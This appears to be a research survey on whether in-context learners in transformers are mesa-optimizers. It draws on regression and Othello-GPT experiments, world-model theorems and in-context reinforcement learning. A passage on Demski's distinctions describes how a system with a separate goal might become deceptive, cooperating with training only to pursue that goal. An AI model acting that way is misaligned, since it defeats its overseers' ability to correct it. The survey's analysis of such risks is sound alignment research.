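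The post's author found the objection persuasive and accepted that an optimizer should be a retargetable search process, one that can serve a different objective when one separable part or input changes. But the author also asked whether a transformer circuit that could follow any of three losses, depending on the prompt, would qualify, and whether it would matter if a number inside the network did the switching instead. A further question was how much of a circuit a researcher can change before it becomes a different circuit. The author guessed that there might be no sharp cutoff, as there is none for "agent".

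### A circuit with three losses

The three losses in the reply were the absolute error, the squared error and the largest single error. A gradient step on either of the first two, for a model with one weight, has the form

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell'(e_i)\,x_i,\qquad e_i = wx_i - y_i$$

where $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss, up to a constant factor. For the largest error, only the worst example contributes to the sum. In the attention construction, the inputs $x_i$ serve as keys and queries, and $\ell'(e_i)$ is what each example's token passes on as its value. Switching the loss therefore means switching the values and leaving everything else alone. Take three examples with the same input, 1, and the answers 2, 2 and 8. Starting from a weight of 0, the three losses differ as follows:

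| Loss | Values passed on | Weight with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −2, −2, −8 | 4 |
| Absolute error | −1, −1, −1 | 2 |
| Largest error | 0, 0, −1 | 5 |

Minimizing squared error gives the mean of the answers, minimizing absolute error gives the median, and minimizing the largest error gives the midpoint between the extremes. The prediction therefore depends on the loss, and a circuit that could switch between losses would have a small, separable part that sets its objective.

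A circuit could behave the same way but contain three complete, separate learners, one for each loss, and a selector that picks one of their outputs. A researcher could not distinguish the two designs by prompting. Adding a fourth loss to the shared design would only require changing the values again, say to the cube of each error, which makes the loss the fourth power of the error, whereas the other design would need a fourth learner. Only the shared design is retargetable in a sense beyond choosing among stored behaviors, and finding out which design a network has requires looking inside it. This fits the view of Hubinger and colleagues that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure.

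The actual regression network is also a little more flexible than nostalgebraist's objection suggests, because its inner loss contains the prompt's examples. To find the weight that minimizes $(w-7)^2$, a user can write the prompt "1 → 7, 1 →" and, with enough layers and a suitable learning rate, get an answer close to 7. With more examples, the same method works for any bowl-shaped quadratic function of several weights, but not for other kinds of objective.

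Even a simple system can be retargetable. Turning a thermostat's dial makes the same switch hold a different temperature, but nobody concludes from this that the thermostat is an agent with aims. Retargetability does give the word "objective" something definite to refer to, such as the dial's setting or the values that tokens pass on, but it doesn't make the system choose its outputs for their effects.

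### Whether the objective has to concern the world

One participant in the same discussion agreed that the networks optimize but argued that this matters little. In this view, the behaviors people fear from mesa-optimizers, such as power-seeking, depend on the function being optimized, and most of the fears don't apply if that function doesn't grade outputs by their consequences in the world. One reply was that the 2019 definition doesn't refer to consequences, and that a definition requiring an objective about consequences would exclude gradient descent, the standard example of an optimizer. The objector accepted the definition but held that it leaves out what is dangerous.

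The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. A further comment called the networks mesa-optimizers and said they optimize only how well an internal representation fits the data in the prompt. On this reading, the result removes one argument against mesa-optimizers, that an internal optimization algorithm is too inefficient or too unnatural for training to find, but it doesn't address the argument that training wouldn't favor an algorithm whose objective concerns the world.

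That estimate of the result's value seems fair, if slightly generous. A single layer learned to take a gradient step on a problem where, as later proofs showed, a preconditioned version of that step is optimal. This leaves open whether training would find an optimizer on a problem with many other decent solutions. The paper's first author said in the discussion that the claim to understand the mechanism held for attention-only transformers on the simple problems studied. Even if a language model contained such a circuit, the circuit might not produce most of what the model writes.

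### Search, control and learning

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, thinks the 2019 definition is too narrow. In *Selection vs Control*, he observes that it covers selection, which means picking from a set of candidates, but excludes control, which means steering something as events unfold, as a thermostat does. He considers both to be kinds of optimization.

His *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* applies the distinction to trained networks. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planner, to reach an objective, which is roughly the 2019 definition. Mesa-control covers any strategy that effectively steers towards an objective, including "dumber" ones that work like a thermostat or consist of memorized moves. Mesa-learning occurs when a system learns to learn although its designers were only trying to make it learn, and it may or may not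 involve search. Language models are an obvious candidate for mesa-learning because they pick up tasks from their prompts as a by-product of predicting text.

Demski's argument for the wider notion of mesa-control is that search shades off into its absence. He lists a series of procedures that runs from brute-force search to a lookup table. All of them can handle the prompt 1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →:

| Procedure | What it might do with the prompt |
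|---|---|
| Brute-force search | Compute the loss for all 1,001 weights from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01, and keep the best |
| Heuristic search | Try whole numbers, then finer steps around the best one |
| Clever iteration, such as Newton's method | Improve one estimate repeatedly: 1, 1.5, 1.875, 1.99 |
| Direct solution, as in calculus | Set the slope of the loss to zero and compute 10/5 = 2 |
| Decision tree | Check whether each answer is twice its input, and if so double the 3 |
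| Lookup table | Find this exact prompt in a list and read off 6 |

Newton's method is in the middle of Demski's list, and Fu's group found that it tracks a 12-layer transformer on regression problems. Deep regression networks therefore belong near the third row. A single layer is closer to the direct solution, since it does one fixed computation, though a less accurate one. The transformers that memorized a small set of training tasks are further down, towards the lookup table.

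Demski proposes not distinguishing searchers from controllers, since the two are equally worrying if they are equally effective at bringing something about, whatever goes on inside them. That makes sense for preventing bad outcomes, but it is less useful for deciding whether an in-context learner pursues anything. If pursuing something means adjusting outputs when they would no longer work, a lookup table of good moves pursues nothing, however effective it is.

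Richard Ngo made a related complaint, that "mesa-control" covers any highly competent policy (a rule for choosing what to do in each situation), which would make the term redundant. He suggested saying "competent policy" instead and adding, where it is true, that the policy implements search or learning. Demski accepted the point and revised his definition to require that a mesa-controller not be totally myopic. A myopic system considers only its present output and not what happens later. A myopic question-answering system could be extremely competent, and even wrong in harmful ways, without steering the world in any direction. Demski admitted that he wasn't sure how to define "myopic".

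In the exchange that followed, Demski mentioned an older definition of his, on which an agent uses an internal search to accomplish an external control task. He thought it might be too restrictive, but it is useful for classifying these learners. VeLO has an external control task, training another network, but it doesn't search. The regression transformer does something like a search, in the weak sense of taking steps through possible functions, but it controls nothing, because its forward pass ends when it outputs a prediction.

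### An objective apart from the model of the world

Demski's remaining distinction may be the most relevant to a system with a rich model of the world. It is whether a system represents its objective separately from its knowledge and combines the two to plan. He gives three reasons why this matters. First, the separation is critical to one account of how highly capable systems might become deceptive, in which training improves a system's knowledge of the world instead of correcting its goal, and the system cooperates with training only to achieve that goal. Second, a system that doesn't recognize a goal as the regularity behind its strategies doesn't "have" the goal in a mechanistic sense. Third, without an explicit goal, there is little reason to expect a system's mistakes to favor the same outcome. Its bad habits would be unrelated, whereas a system with a separate wrong goal would use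 all its knowledge to pursue that goal.

A commenter disagreed that a network must represent an objective explicitly to have one. A central value could be spread over many interlocking heuristics that together implement much the same logic, just as people hiding a motive may act on it through small habits. This is possible, so failing to find a separate objective inside a network wouldn't prove that it has none.

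In the regression network, the inner loss scores the model, which is the fitted function. This differs from the relationship Demski describes, in which a planner uses a model of how things work to find actions whose outcomes score well on an objective. The difference is clearest in the transformers trained on simulated systems, where the fitted matrix $\Phi$ is a model of how one state leads to the next. The inner loss measures how well $\Phi$ accounts for the states seen so far, and no second objective scores how good the predicted states are.

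### Language models and the ingredients for mesa-optimization

Evan Hubinger has long held that language modelling has all the ingredients needed to produce mesa-optimizers. Part of his argument is that outer training can change a model's weights only after the model has produced its output, so if doing well on a prompt requires learning something from it, the model has to learn it during the forward pass. Predicting what a person will write next is like this, because the model has to work out from the prompt what the person is trying to do. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* adds that some tasks reward internal search more than others. A model can play tic-tac-toe perfectly with a few simple rules, so it has no need to search. Survival on the savanna seems to have favored creatures that could plan, and predicting all human text is surely closer to surviving on the savanna than to playing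 tic-tac-toe.

The argument establishes that something in the forward pass must adapt to the prompt, but not whether that something is a search. Hubinger said he used the word "learning" vaguely on purpose. Rohin Shah, commenting on networks that learn within an episode of reinforcement learning, compared this to a Pong program that looks at where the ball is before it moves the paddle. Any decent policy depends on what it observes, and calling this a learned learning algorithm makes it sound somewhat mysterious.

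An example from Demski shows how gradual the change from stored knowledge to in-context learning can be. A model learns to predict the weather in a place where rain always lasts exactly two days. After one rainy day it predicts another, with its weights frozen, which looks like learning from one example but is only knowledge of the climate. If the rainy spells vary in length, and then the pattern itself drifts so that rain sometimes alternates with sun and sometimes comes in runs, the model has to estimate the current pattern from recent days. Its forecasts then improve with every day it sees. It now resembles a general learning algorithm, but it has acquired no new objective and still only forecasts tomorrow's weather from the days before.

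If a language model does contain a learner with an inner loss, that loss presumably also measures fit to the prompt. It is a criterion for choosing between functions, not a preference about how the world should be. A language model's own output becomes part of its prompt, so a system that pursued a low inner loss as an outcome could write text that is easy to fit, such as the same number over and over. The gradient circuit can't do this because it computes nothing about how an output will change later data. It only adjusts the function to fit the examples it is given. Whether some other part of a large model uses the fitted function to bring something about depends on what else the model represents, and the regression networks represent nothing beyond that function.

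## World models in transformers, and whether in-context learning uses them

A large language model represents far more than the functions it may fit to a prompt, and people often describe this by saying it has a "world model". The term is loose: Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers have applied it to models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy, which only chooses actions, can count as containing one implicitly. Three of its meanings matter for whether the in-context learner pursues anything.

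### Three things called a world model

A network has a state representation if a researcher can read the current state of some environment, such as the positions of the discs on a board, from the network's activations. A dynamics model also captures how states change, well enough to predict what follows when someone alters the state. A system has a model of its own effects if its dynamics model includes its outputs among the causes.

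The board game Othello shows the difference. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. Suppose one row reads black, white, white, empty, and it is black's turn. A state representation holds this row, which is enough to work out that black may play on the empty square. A dynamics model also predicts the result of the move, four black discs, and still predicts correctly if one of the white discs is first swapped for a black one. A system with a model of its own effects could compute that the row will turn black if it outputs this square and stay the same if it outputs one elsewhere.

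A program that lists the legal moves in a board game needs only the current state. It never computes the position after a move, so it can't choose a move based on its result. A spectator who knows the rules can predict which pieces each move will capture, but this requires only a model of how moves change the board, not a representation of the spectator's own actions. Finding a representation of the board inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network represents its outputs as changing anything.

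### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in records of Othello games. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square where a player can move, which excludes the four center squares because they are filled at the start. The training included no description of the board, the rules, or winning. They trained one version on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for testing, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

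The version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first in 0.01% of cases, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorized games can't explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and a network trained on the rest still had an error rate of 0.02%.

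To look for the board in the networks' activations, they trained probes, small classifiers that predict a feature from those activations. At the best layer, a two-layer probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares in the random-game network, compared with about 25% in an untrained one. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, never got below 20% error.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe detected a different disc on one square, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors (missing or extra moves), compared with 2.68 without the alteration. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network can't have seen those boards in training, so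 it must be computing legal moves from something that works like a board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they classified discs as black or white, whereas the network records them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for these categories classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, against 75% for black and white. Nanda and colleagues could then change how the network represented a disc by adding a single vector to the activations, which left 0.10 errors on average.

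They called the two categories "mine" and "yours". These labels describe whoever plays next, so they swap at every move. The network predicts both players' moves in the same way and doesn't take a side.

Othello-GPT represents the state of the board, and its predictions depend on that representation, though not always completely. Nanda and colleagues found that, from around the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so the network may be able to predict them without working out the whole board first. The evidence for a dynamics model is weaker. The network marks which discs have just changed color, and removing such a mark changes its predictions, but it works out each board from the whole list of moves rather than by updating the previous board.

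There is no reason to expect the network to model the effects of its own moves. In the random games every legal move was equally likely, so the best prediction gave each the same probability regardless of its consequences, and computing those consequences would not have improved the network's predictions.

Evidence for an internal board representation extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that the board layout could be recovered without supervision with up to 99% accuracy, and that the models learned very similar board features.

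### Good predictors with incoherent maps

A network can predict well and still have a poor model of what it predicts. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the discs, makes a valid move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full. If we looked only at its next moves, the program would seem to understand the game almost perfectly.

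Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. Their compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. For example, going east and then north usually leads to the same corner as going north and then east, so the model should allow the same routes onward after either. Their distinction test checks whether the model allows different continuations after sequences that lead to different states.

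They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan, a map of 4,580 intersections. Each sequence began with an origin and a destination. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with random variation to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. The scores, as percentages, were:

| Training routes | Next turn is valid | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
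|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 |
| Shortest, with variation | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 |

The first two columns show the kind of evidence that researchers had used for Othello-GPT, and the networks do very well on both. The network trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. But when Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk network's directions, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

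The incoherence hurt performance when the task changed. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with other valid turns, as a road closure might require, the share of valid trips fell from 99% to about two thirds. With 10% replaced, fewer than one in ten trips were valid. The random-walk network still completed 97% of its trips when half of its turns were random detours.

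So the network had a state representation from which a probe could read the location, but it lacked a coherent dynamics model and didn't reliably infer what the location implied.

The same tests support the earlier finding about Othello, but only for the network trained on random games. It scored 98% on compression and 100% on distinction recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0% and 27%. This is a little surprising, since experts choose moves for their consequences and their games might be expected to teach more about them. But random play reaches more varied positions. The random-game network also had far more training data, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of variety, but quantity can't be the whole explanation. In the taxi experiment, there were about ten times as many varied shortest routes as plain ones, and training on them produced no better map.

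Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models, none newer than 2024, puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had only one solution. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it passed the compression test only 21% of the time. The test is harsh because one inconsistent verdict counts as failure. Newer models might do better.

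A second study tests the world model through what a network learns next. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give a trained network many small artificial datasets that fit a proposed world model, and look at how it extends each one to new inputs. For example, they can assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each Othello board, show the network some labelled games, and ask about others. If the network generalizes by board, two games that end in the same position should get the same answer. Their measure of this is

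$$\text{R-IB}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(\hat m_D(x),\hat m_D(x'))\;\big|\;\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big]$$

where $\hat m_D$ is what the network has learned from dataset $D$, $\phi(x)$ is the state that input $x$ leads to, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. A network that always answers 0 would score perfectly, so a companion measure checks that inputs with different states get different answers often enough.

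Their main example is a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the paths of planets well, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. Its force predictions implied a law of gravity that did not resemble Newton's and changed with the sample of data.

Part of this failure may come from the data. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass, so the orbits contain almost no information about a quantity needed to calculate the force. This could explain errors in the size of the force, but not a formula with the wrong form.

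In Othello, the networks tended to generalize by the set of legal next moves rather than by the full board. With further training, they tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike, even though the boards differed in ways that matter later in the game. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because the board can be readable from a network's activations and influence its move predictions even if further learning in that network follows a coarser feature, such as the set of legal moves.

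### In the same network, or used by the learner

Vafa's 2025 paper defines a foundation model as anything that takes in a dataset and returns a prediction function, explicitly including a language model that gets the dataset in its prompt. The test therefore also applies to in-context learners. The question is whether such a learner generalizes according to what the network represents about the world.

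There is a clear mechanism by which it could. In von Oswald and colleagues' sine-wave experiment, attention took its gradient step on features that a feed-forward network had computed from the inputs. In a large language model the features could be facts about the world. Take the prompt

Oslo → 127, Cairo → 67, Quito →

The rule is twice the latitude plus seven, which gives 127 for Oslo at about 60 degrees north, 67 for Cairo at about 30, and about 7 for Quito, which is almost on the equator. The latitudes have to come from training, since the prompt doesn't contain them, and the numbers 2 and 7 have to come from the prompt, since probably nobody has published this rule. A model that answers 7 has therefore combined the two. A linear learner couldn't find the rule from the letters of the names, but with a latitude feature it needs only two examples.

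A correct answer wouldn't show which internal states the learner had used. To find out, a researcher could edit the activations for "Quito", as in the Othello experiments, so that a probe reads Lima's latitude, about 12 degrees south. If the learner uses that feature, its answer should move from 7 to about −17. If the answer stays at 7, the network contains the latitude that the probe reads, but this learner doesn't use it. Without such an edit, finding a map and a learner in the same model is weak evidence that the learner uses the map.

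The prompt can also change the model's representations. *In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park et al., 2024) assigned ordinary words such as "apple" and "bird" to points on a hidden grid and gave a language model long lists of words produced by random walks between neighboring points. When the prompt was short, the model's activations for the words reflected their usual meanings. As the walk got longer, the activations rearranged into the shape of the grid, and the model increasingly predicted words that neighbored the current one on it. When the words were days of the week, their usual order persisted alongside the new one.

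The grid representation exists only for the length of a prompt, so it is more likely than a fact stored in the weights to be something the in-context learner has made. But the improved predictions don't show that the model uses the grid to make them, because a copying head could also produce valid neighbors by repeating words that have followed "apple" earlier in the prompt. One could distinguish these explanations by testing the model on neighbors that have never appeared side by side in the prompt, or by moving a word on the internal grid and checking whether the predictions change to match.

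Tracking a state also differs from learning, although both use the prompt. Othello-GPT works out the board from the moves so far, but the rules of Othello are in its weights. A network that had to infer unfamiliar rules from the moves would be learning in a stronger sense.

### Learning the rules of an environment from the prompt

Wang, Chen and colleagues study this stronger case in *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025). Their network, L2World, predicts the next observation from a history of observations and actions in an environment whose rules vary. It is a relative of the transformer that uses a form of linear attention to handle very long histories.

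They distinguish two ways a longer history can help. In environment recognition, the network has stored a model of every training environment and uses the history to work out which one it is in, much as Xie and colleagues' networks infer a stored concept. In environment learning, the network instead estimates the rules from the history itself, for instance from a lever having opened a door in nine of ten tries.

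Wang and colleagues prove upper bounds on the error of recognition and of learning in a new environment. The bound for recognition includes a term that never shrinks, the gap between the new environment and the closest one in training. The bound for learning is inversely proportional to the square root of the length of the history, so four times as much history halves it. Both bounds are loose. With ten states, ten possible observations and two actions, the bound for learning applies only after about 11,800 steps (at 95% confidence), and then guarantees only an error below roughly 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bounds are useful for predicting what favors each mechanism. Many simple, varied environments and long histories should favor learning, while few environments and long training should favor recognition.

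Experiments on a standard control problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues varied gravity, the two masses and the length of the pole. A network trained on four versions of the cart-pole did well on those four and much worse on new ones. Networks trained on up to 8,000 versions did better on new ones, but the network trained on 8,000 needed more than ten steps of history to overtake the one trained on four. A copy of the network trained on four, saved before training finished, did better on new versions than the finished network. Wurgaft and colleagues saw the same change from generalizing to memorizing in their simpler tasks.

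For 130 new cart-poles, the researchers also calculated the error from predicting with the true physics of the best-fitting training environment. The four-version network's largest errors were close to this value, as expected if it was recognizing environments. With more training environments, the largest errors fell below this value, so those networks can't just have been choosing among the environments they were trained on.

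Results in randomly generated mazes were similar. Wang and colleagues trained one network on 32,000 mazes and another on 128, using the same total number of images. They measured how closely each network's predicted next image matched the real one, in decibels (higher is better). After 10,000 steps, the 128-maze network scored higher in the mazes it had trained on (26.0 against 25.1) but lower in new ones (21.5 against 24.7). When they shuffled 20% or 50% of the observations in the history, the 32,000-maze network lost more accuracy than the other, which suggests that it relied more on the history and less on its weights.

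These networks learn a dynamics model during a forward pass and use it to make predictions, as happened on a much smaller scale in von Oswald and colleagues' simulated systems. So an in-context learner can build a dynamics model as well as draw on stored knowledge.

The maze network also takes actions into account, predicting what the camera will show after each of 17 possible movements. But another program chose the movements in its training data, and the network's own outputs are predicted images that change nothing in the maze. So its dynamics model includes actions, but it has no model of its own effects.

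### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment's dynamics. The proof extracts this model from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules never change, the agent can always see the state, and every state is reachable from every other.
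- The agent takes in a goal and the history so far, and outputs an action without any randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as "reach this state eventually, then that one in the next step", or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent succeeds at least $(1-\delta)$ times as often as the best possible agent would.

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.7, and a researcher wants to find this number using only the agent's choices. The researcher offers a goal with two alternatives. In both, the agent pulls the lever ten times, but in one the hatch must open at most $r$ times, and in the other it must open more than $r$ times. Each alternative requires a different first action, so the agent's first action shows which one it is going for.

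If $r$ is 6, the hatch has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a perfect agent takes that alternative. If $r$ is 7, the hatch has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so the agent switches. The researcher can conclude from a switch at seven that the probability of a pull opening the hatch is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pulls, the switch comes at 70, and the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704. Repeating this for every state and action gives the environment's full table of transition probabilities.

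An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. Richens and colleagues prove that for a transition with probability $P$ the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the lever, with goals of up to 101 sub-goals and $\delta$ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. For a transition that happens 1% of the time, the limit on the error is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that rare events happen at all. For any failure rate below 100%, the limit shrinks as the goals get longer.

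Richens and colleagues prove the opposite for agents that care only about the next state. The choices of even a perfect agent of this kind reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability, because the agent only has to know which action is more likely to work. It would choose the same way whether the chances were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.5.

The assumption of competence at every goal is very strong, and they tested what happens without it. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, their trained agents failed completely at some goals. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and its accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

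Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the other assumptions. Cifuentes proves that an agent that acts partly at random must also contain a world model, provided that $\delta$ is below one half, although the extracted model is less precise. With goals of up to 201 sub-goals, the error bound for the lever is 0.07 for an agent that may randomize and 0.05 for one that doesn't. The extension also covers environments that the agent sees only in part, and requires competence at far fewer goals.

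The taxi networks found excellent routes without a coherent map, which is consistent with the theorem. Their goal was always to reach one destination, a single sub-goal, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that depth. They also broke down after detours, whereas the theorem is about agents that can handle long combinations of goals.

The extracted model describes how the agent's own actions change the environment. However, Richens and colleagues say the theorem shows only that the policy encodes such a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The agent's choices across many goals contain the information, but the agent need not have a separate model that it consults.

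The theorem also doesn't hold in reverse. A capable agent must have a world model, but a system can have an accurate world model without being an agent. Richens and colleagues point out that a planner could use an accurate model to find good actions for any well-defined objective, but the planner and the objective have to come from somewhere else. Even in the theorem, whoever queries the agent supplies the goals, so an agent that meets the conditions perfectly might have no goal of its own.

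Language models could learn about actions and their effects from text alone. Zhu observes that text is full of people doing things and of what happened next, so next-token prediction can teach a model both what people tend to do in a situation and what tends to follow. Most of those actions are other people's, so to model its own effects, a language model would also have to represent the text it is producing as one of the causes.

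## In-context reinforcement learning: learning from reward within a prompt

The in-context learners described so far fit a function to data that their own outputs don't affect. An in-context reinforcement learner acts, reads in its input how well the action turned out, and uses that to choose its next action, all with its weights fixed. A gambler learns the same way by trying several slot machines and drifting towards the ones that pay. If a machine stops paying, the gambler moves on. Changing one's outputs when they no longer bring about an outcome is half of what pursuit means, so if any in-context learner pursues something, it is most likely to be a reinforcement learner.

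### Value and prediction error

In reinforcement learning, the value of an action $a$ in a state $s$, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total reward a learner can expect after taking it. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Q-learning estimates these values by trial and error. After each action it computes the temporal-difference error, or TD error,

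$$\delta = r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the reward received and $s'$ is the state that follows. It then moves the old estimate part of the way, with a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\delta$$

The error is positive when things went better than expected and negative when they went worse.

Suppose a player first chooses between two rooms, which gives no reward, and then opens one of two drawers in the chosen room. One drawer in the right-hand room gives a reward of 10. All values start at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. On the first visit, entering the right-hand room gives an error of 0, and opening the rewarded drawer gives an error of 10, so the drawer's value rises to 5. On the second visit, the error on entering the room is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of going right rises to 2.25. The value has moved back from the reward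 to the earlier choice that led to it. A "myopic" learner, with $\gamma$ set to 0, would learn which drawer to open but never which room to enter.

### Networks that learn after training has stopped

The idea of training a network to learn from reward within its own activations dates from 2016. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) gave an LSTM a series of games with two slot machines, or "arms". Each game lasted 100 pulls and had new odds for both arms. At every pull the network received its last action, the resulting reward, and the number of the pull. An ordinary reinforcement-learning method adjusted the weights over 20,000 games. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on new games. It lost less reward to bad choices than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed methods, though more than the Gittins index, which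 is optimal for this problem. A network without the reward among its inputs performed at chance.

Reward therefore affects this network in two ways. The training program uses it to change the weights, as in any reinforcement learning, and the network also receives it as an input. Once the weights are frozen, reward affects the network only as an input. The objection that models don't get reward is true of most trained systems, but not of this one.

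Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, developed the same method independently. They let a recurrent network play several episodes in the same environment, keeping its memory between episodes and erasing it only when the environment changed. They compared it with the best hand-designed methods on slot machines and on small random environments with ten states and five actions. The average total rewards were:

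| Problem | Random play | Best hand-designed method | Learned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Random environments, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Random environments, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1973.9 | 1913.7 |

The network did best when there was little time to learn, and fell behind on long problems. At least for the slot machines, the architecture was capable of more, but outer training by reward hadn't found the better learner. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins index, it played as well as the index.

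The learned procedure can differ a lot from the one that trained it. In one of Wang and colleagues' games, the odds changed slowly or quickly, and the network behaved as though its learning rate was higher when they changed quickly. It did better than a learner with any fixed learning rate.

Another game had eleven arms. Nine paid 1, one paid 5, and the eleventh paid a small amount that identified the good arm, so that a payout of 0.2 meant arm 2. Over the five pulls of a game, a player who tries the ten ordinary arms one by one earns 11 on average. The network learned to start with the eleventh arm, which earns about 20.6 on average, although the first pull pays less than any other would. The informative arm was the same in every game, so a fixed habit of pulling it first, followed by a rule for reading its payout, would produce the same behavior as choosing to give up immediate reward for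 a larger later one.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues later proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018) that brains work similarly. On their theory, dopamine slowly adjusts the connections in the prefrontal cortex, which produces a second, faster learning algorithm in that region's activity. Humans would then have an extra layer between evolution and behavior, because evolution built one learner and that learner produced another.

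### A learning algorithm, or a policy with a memory

Rohin Shah's remark about the Pong program that looks at the ball comes from an argument about these networks. In a slot-machine game, the best policy has to keep track of past rewards, because nothing else shows which arm is better. Reinforcement learning usually finds a near-optimal policy on problems this simple. Shah argued that anyone who knew both facts could have predicted the result, so it shouldn't make anybody more confident that networks come to contain internal search. He was willing to call the result a learned learning algorithm, but he objected to inferring search from good behavior, because a network might have memorized what good behavior looks like.

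*Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) describes two alternative ways to view such a network, as a freestanding learning algorithm that runs in the activations or as a policy for an environment whose hidden part is the current task.

Some participants in the discussion suspected that the networks only followed a crude rule, such as repeating whatever had recently earned the most reward and occasionally trying something else. Others replied that other work on these networks had found that they track the quantities an ideal Bayesian learner would need, so outer training had in effect given them a good learning strategy in advance. Wang and colleagues' results support this reply, since a crude rule probably would not have beaten Thompson sampling or adapted to how fast the odds changed.

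Another reply pointed to an experiment that seems to show planning. The first of two choices led to place A or place B, and each option led to its usual place with probability 0.75 and to the other with probability 0.25. One place gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better place changed from game to game. Suppose the network picks the option that usually leads to B, lands in A by luck, and gets a reward. A simple habit learner repeats the choice that came before the reward. A planner infers that A is probably the better place and switches to the option that usually leads there, which raises its chance of reward on the next try from 0.34 to 0.66. The network switched, as a planner would, although its training method does no planning.

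Wang and colleagues warn that the pattern has other interpretations, and one follows from their own set-up. The probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 never changed, so outer training could store a two-line rule that chooses the first option after a reward in A and the second after a reward in B. This rule needs no look-ahead, so Shah seems right that these results provide little evidence about search.

But whether the network pursues anything doesn't depend on which description is better, since the dog that tries a second door is also following a policy that depends on what it has observed. How the network uses the reward matters more. The reward is one more number among the inputs, as a commenter pointed out, and outer training determined what the network does with it. In the slot-machine games, the network repeats actions that were followed by high numbers. If an experimenter fed it false high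 numbers for the worse arm after the freeze, it would presumably settle on that arm. Any aim it has would then concern the number in its input, not the reward used in outer training.

### Llama 3 on a two-step task

Language models have mostly learned by predicting text, not by playing a planned series of reward games. Before researchers looked inside language models for reward learning, Laskin and co-authors (2022) showed that training on prediction can be enough to produce it. Their method, algorithm distillation, trained a transformer to predict the next action in records of other programs learning tasks by trial and error. The records run from clumsy early attempts to skilled late ones, so the transformer has to improve as it goes along to predict them. On new tasks, it improved from episode to episode with its weights fixed, and it could learn from fewer attempts than the program it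 had copied.
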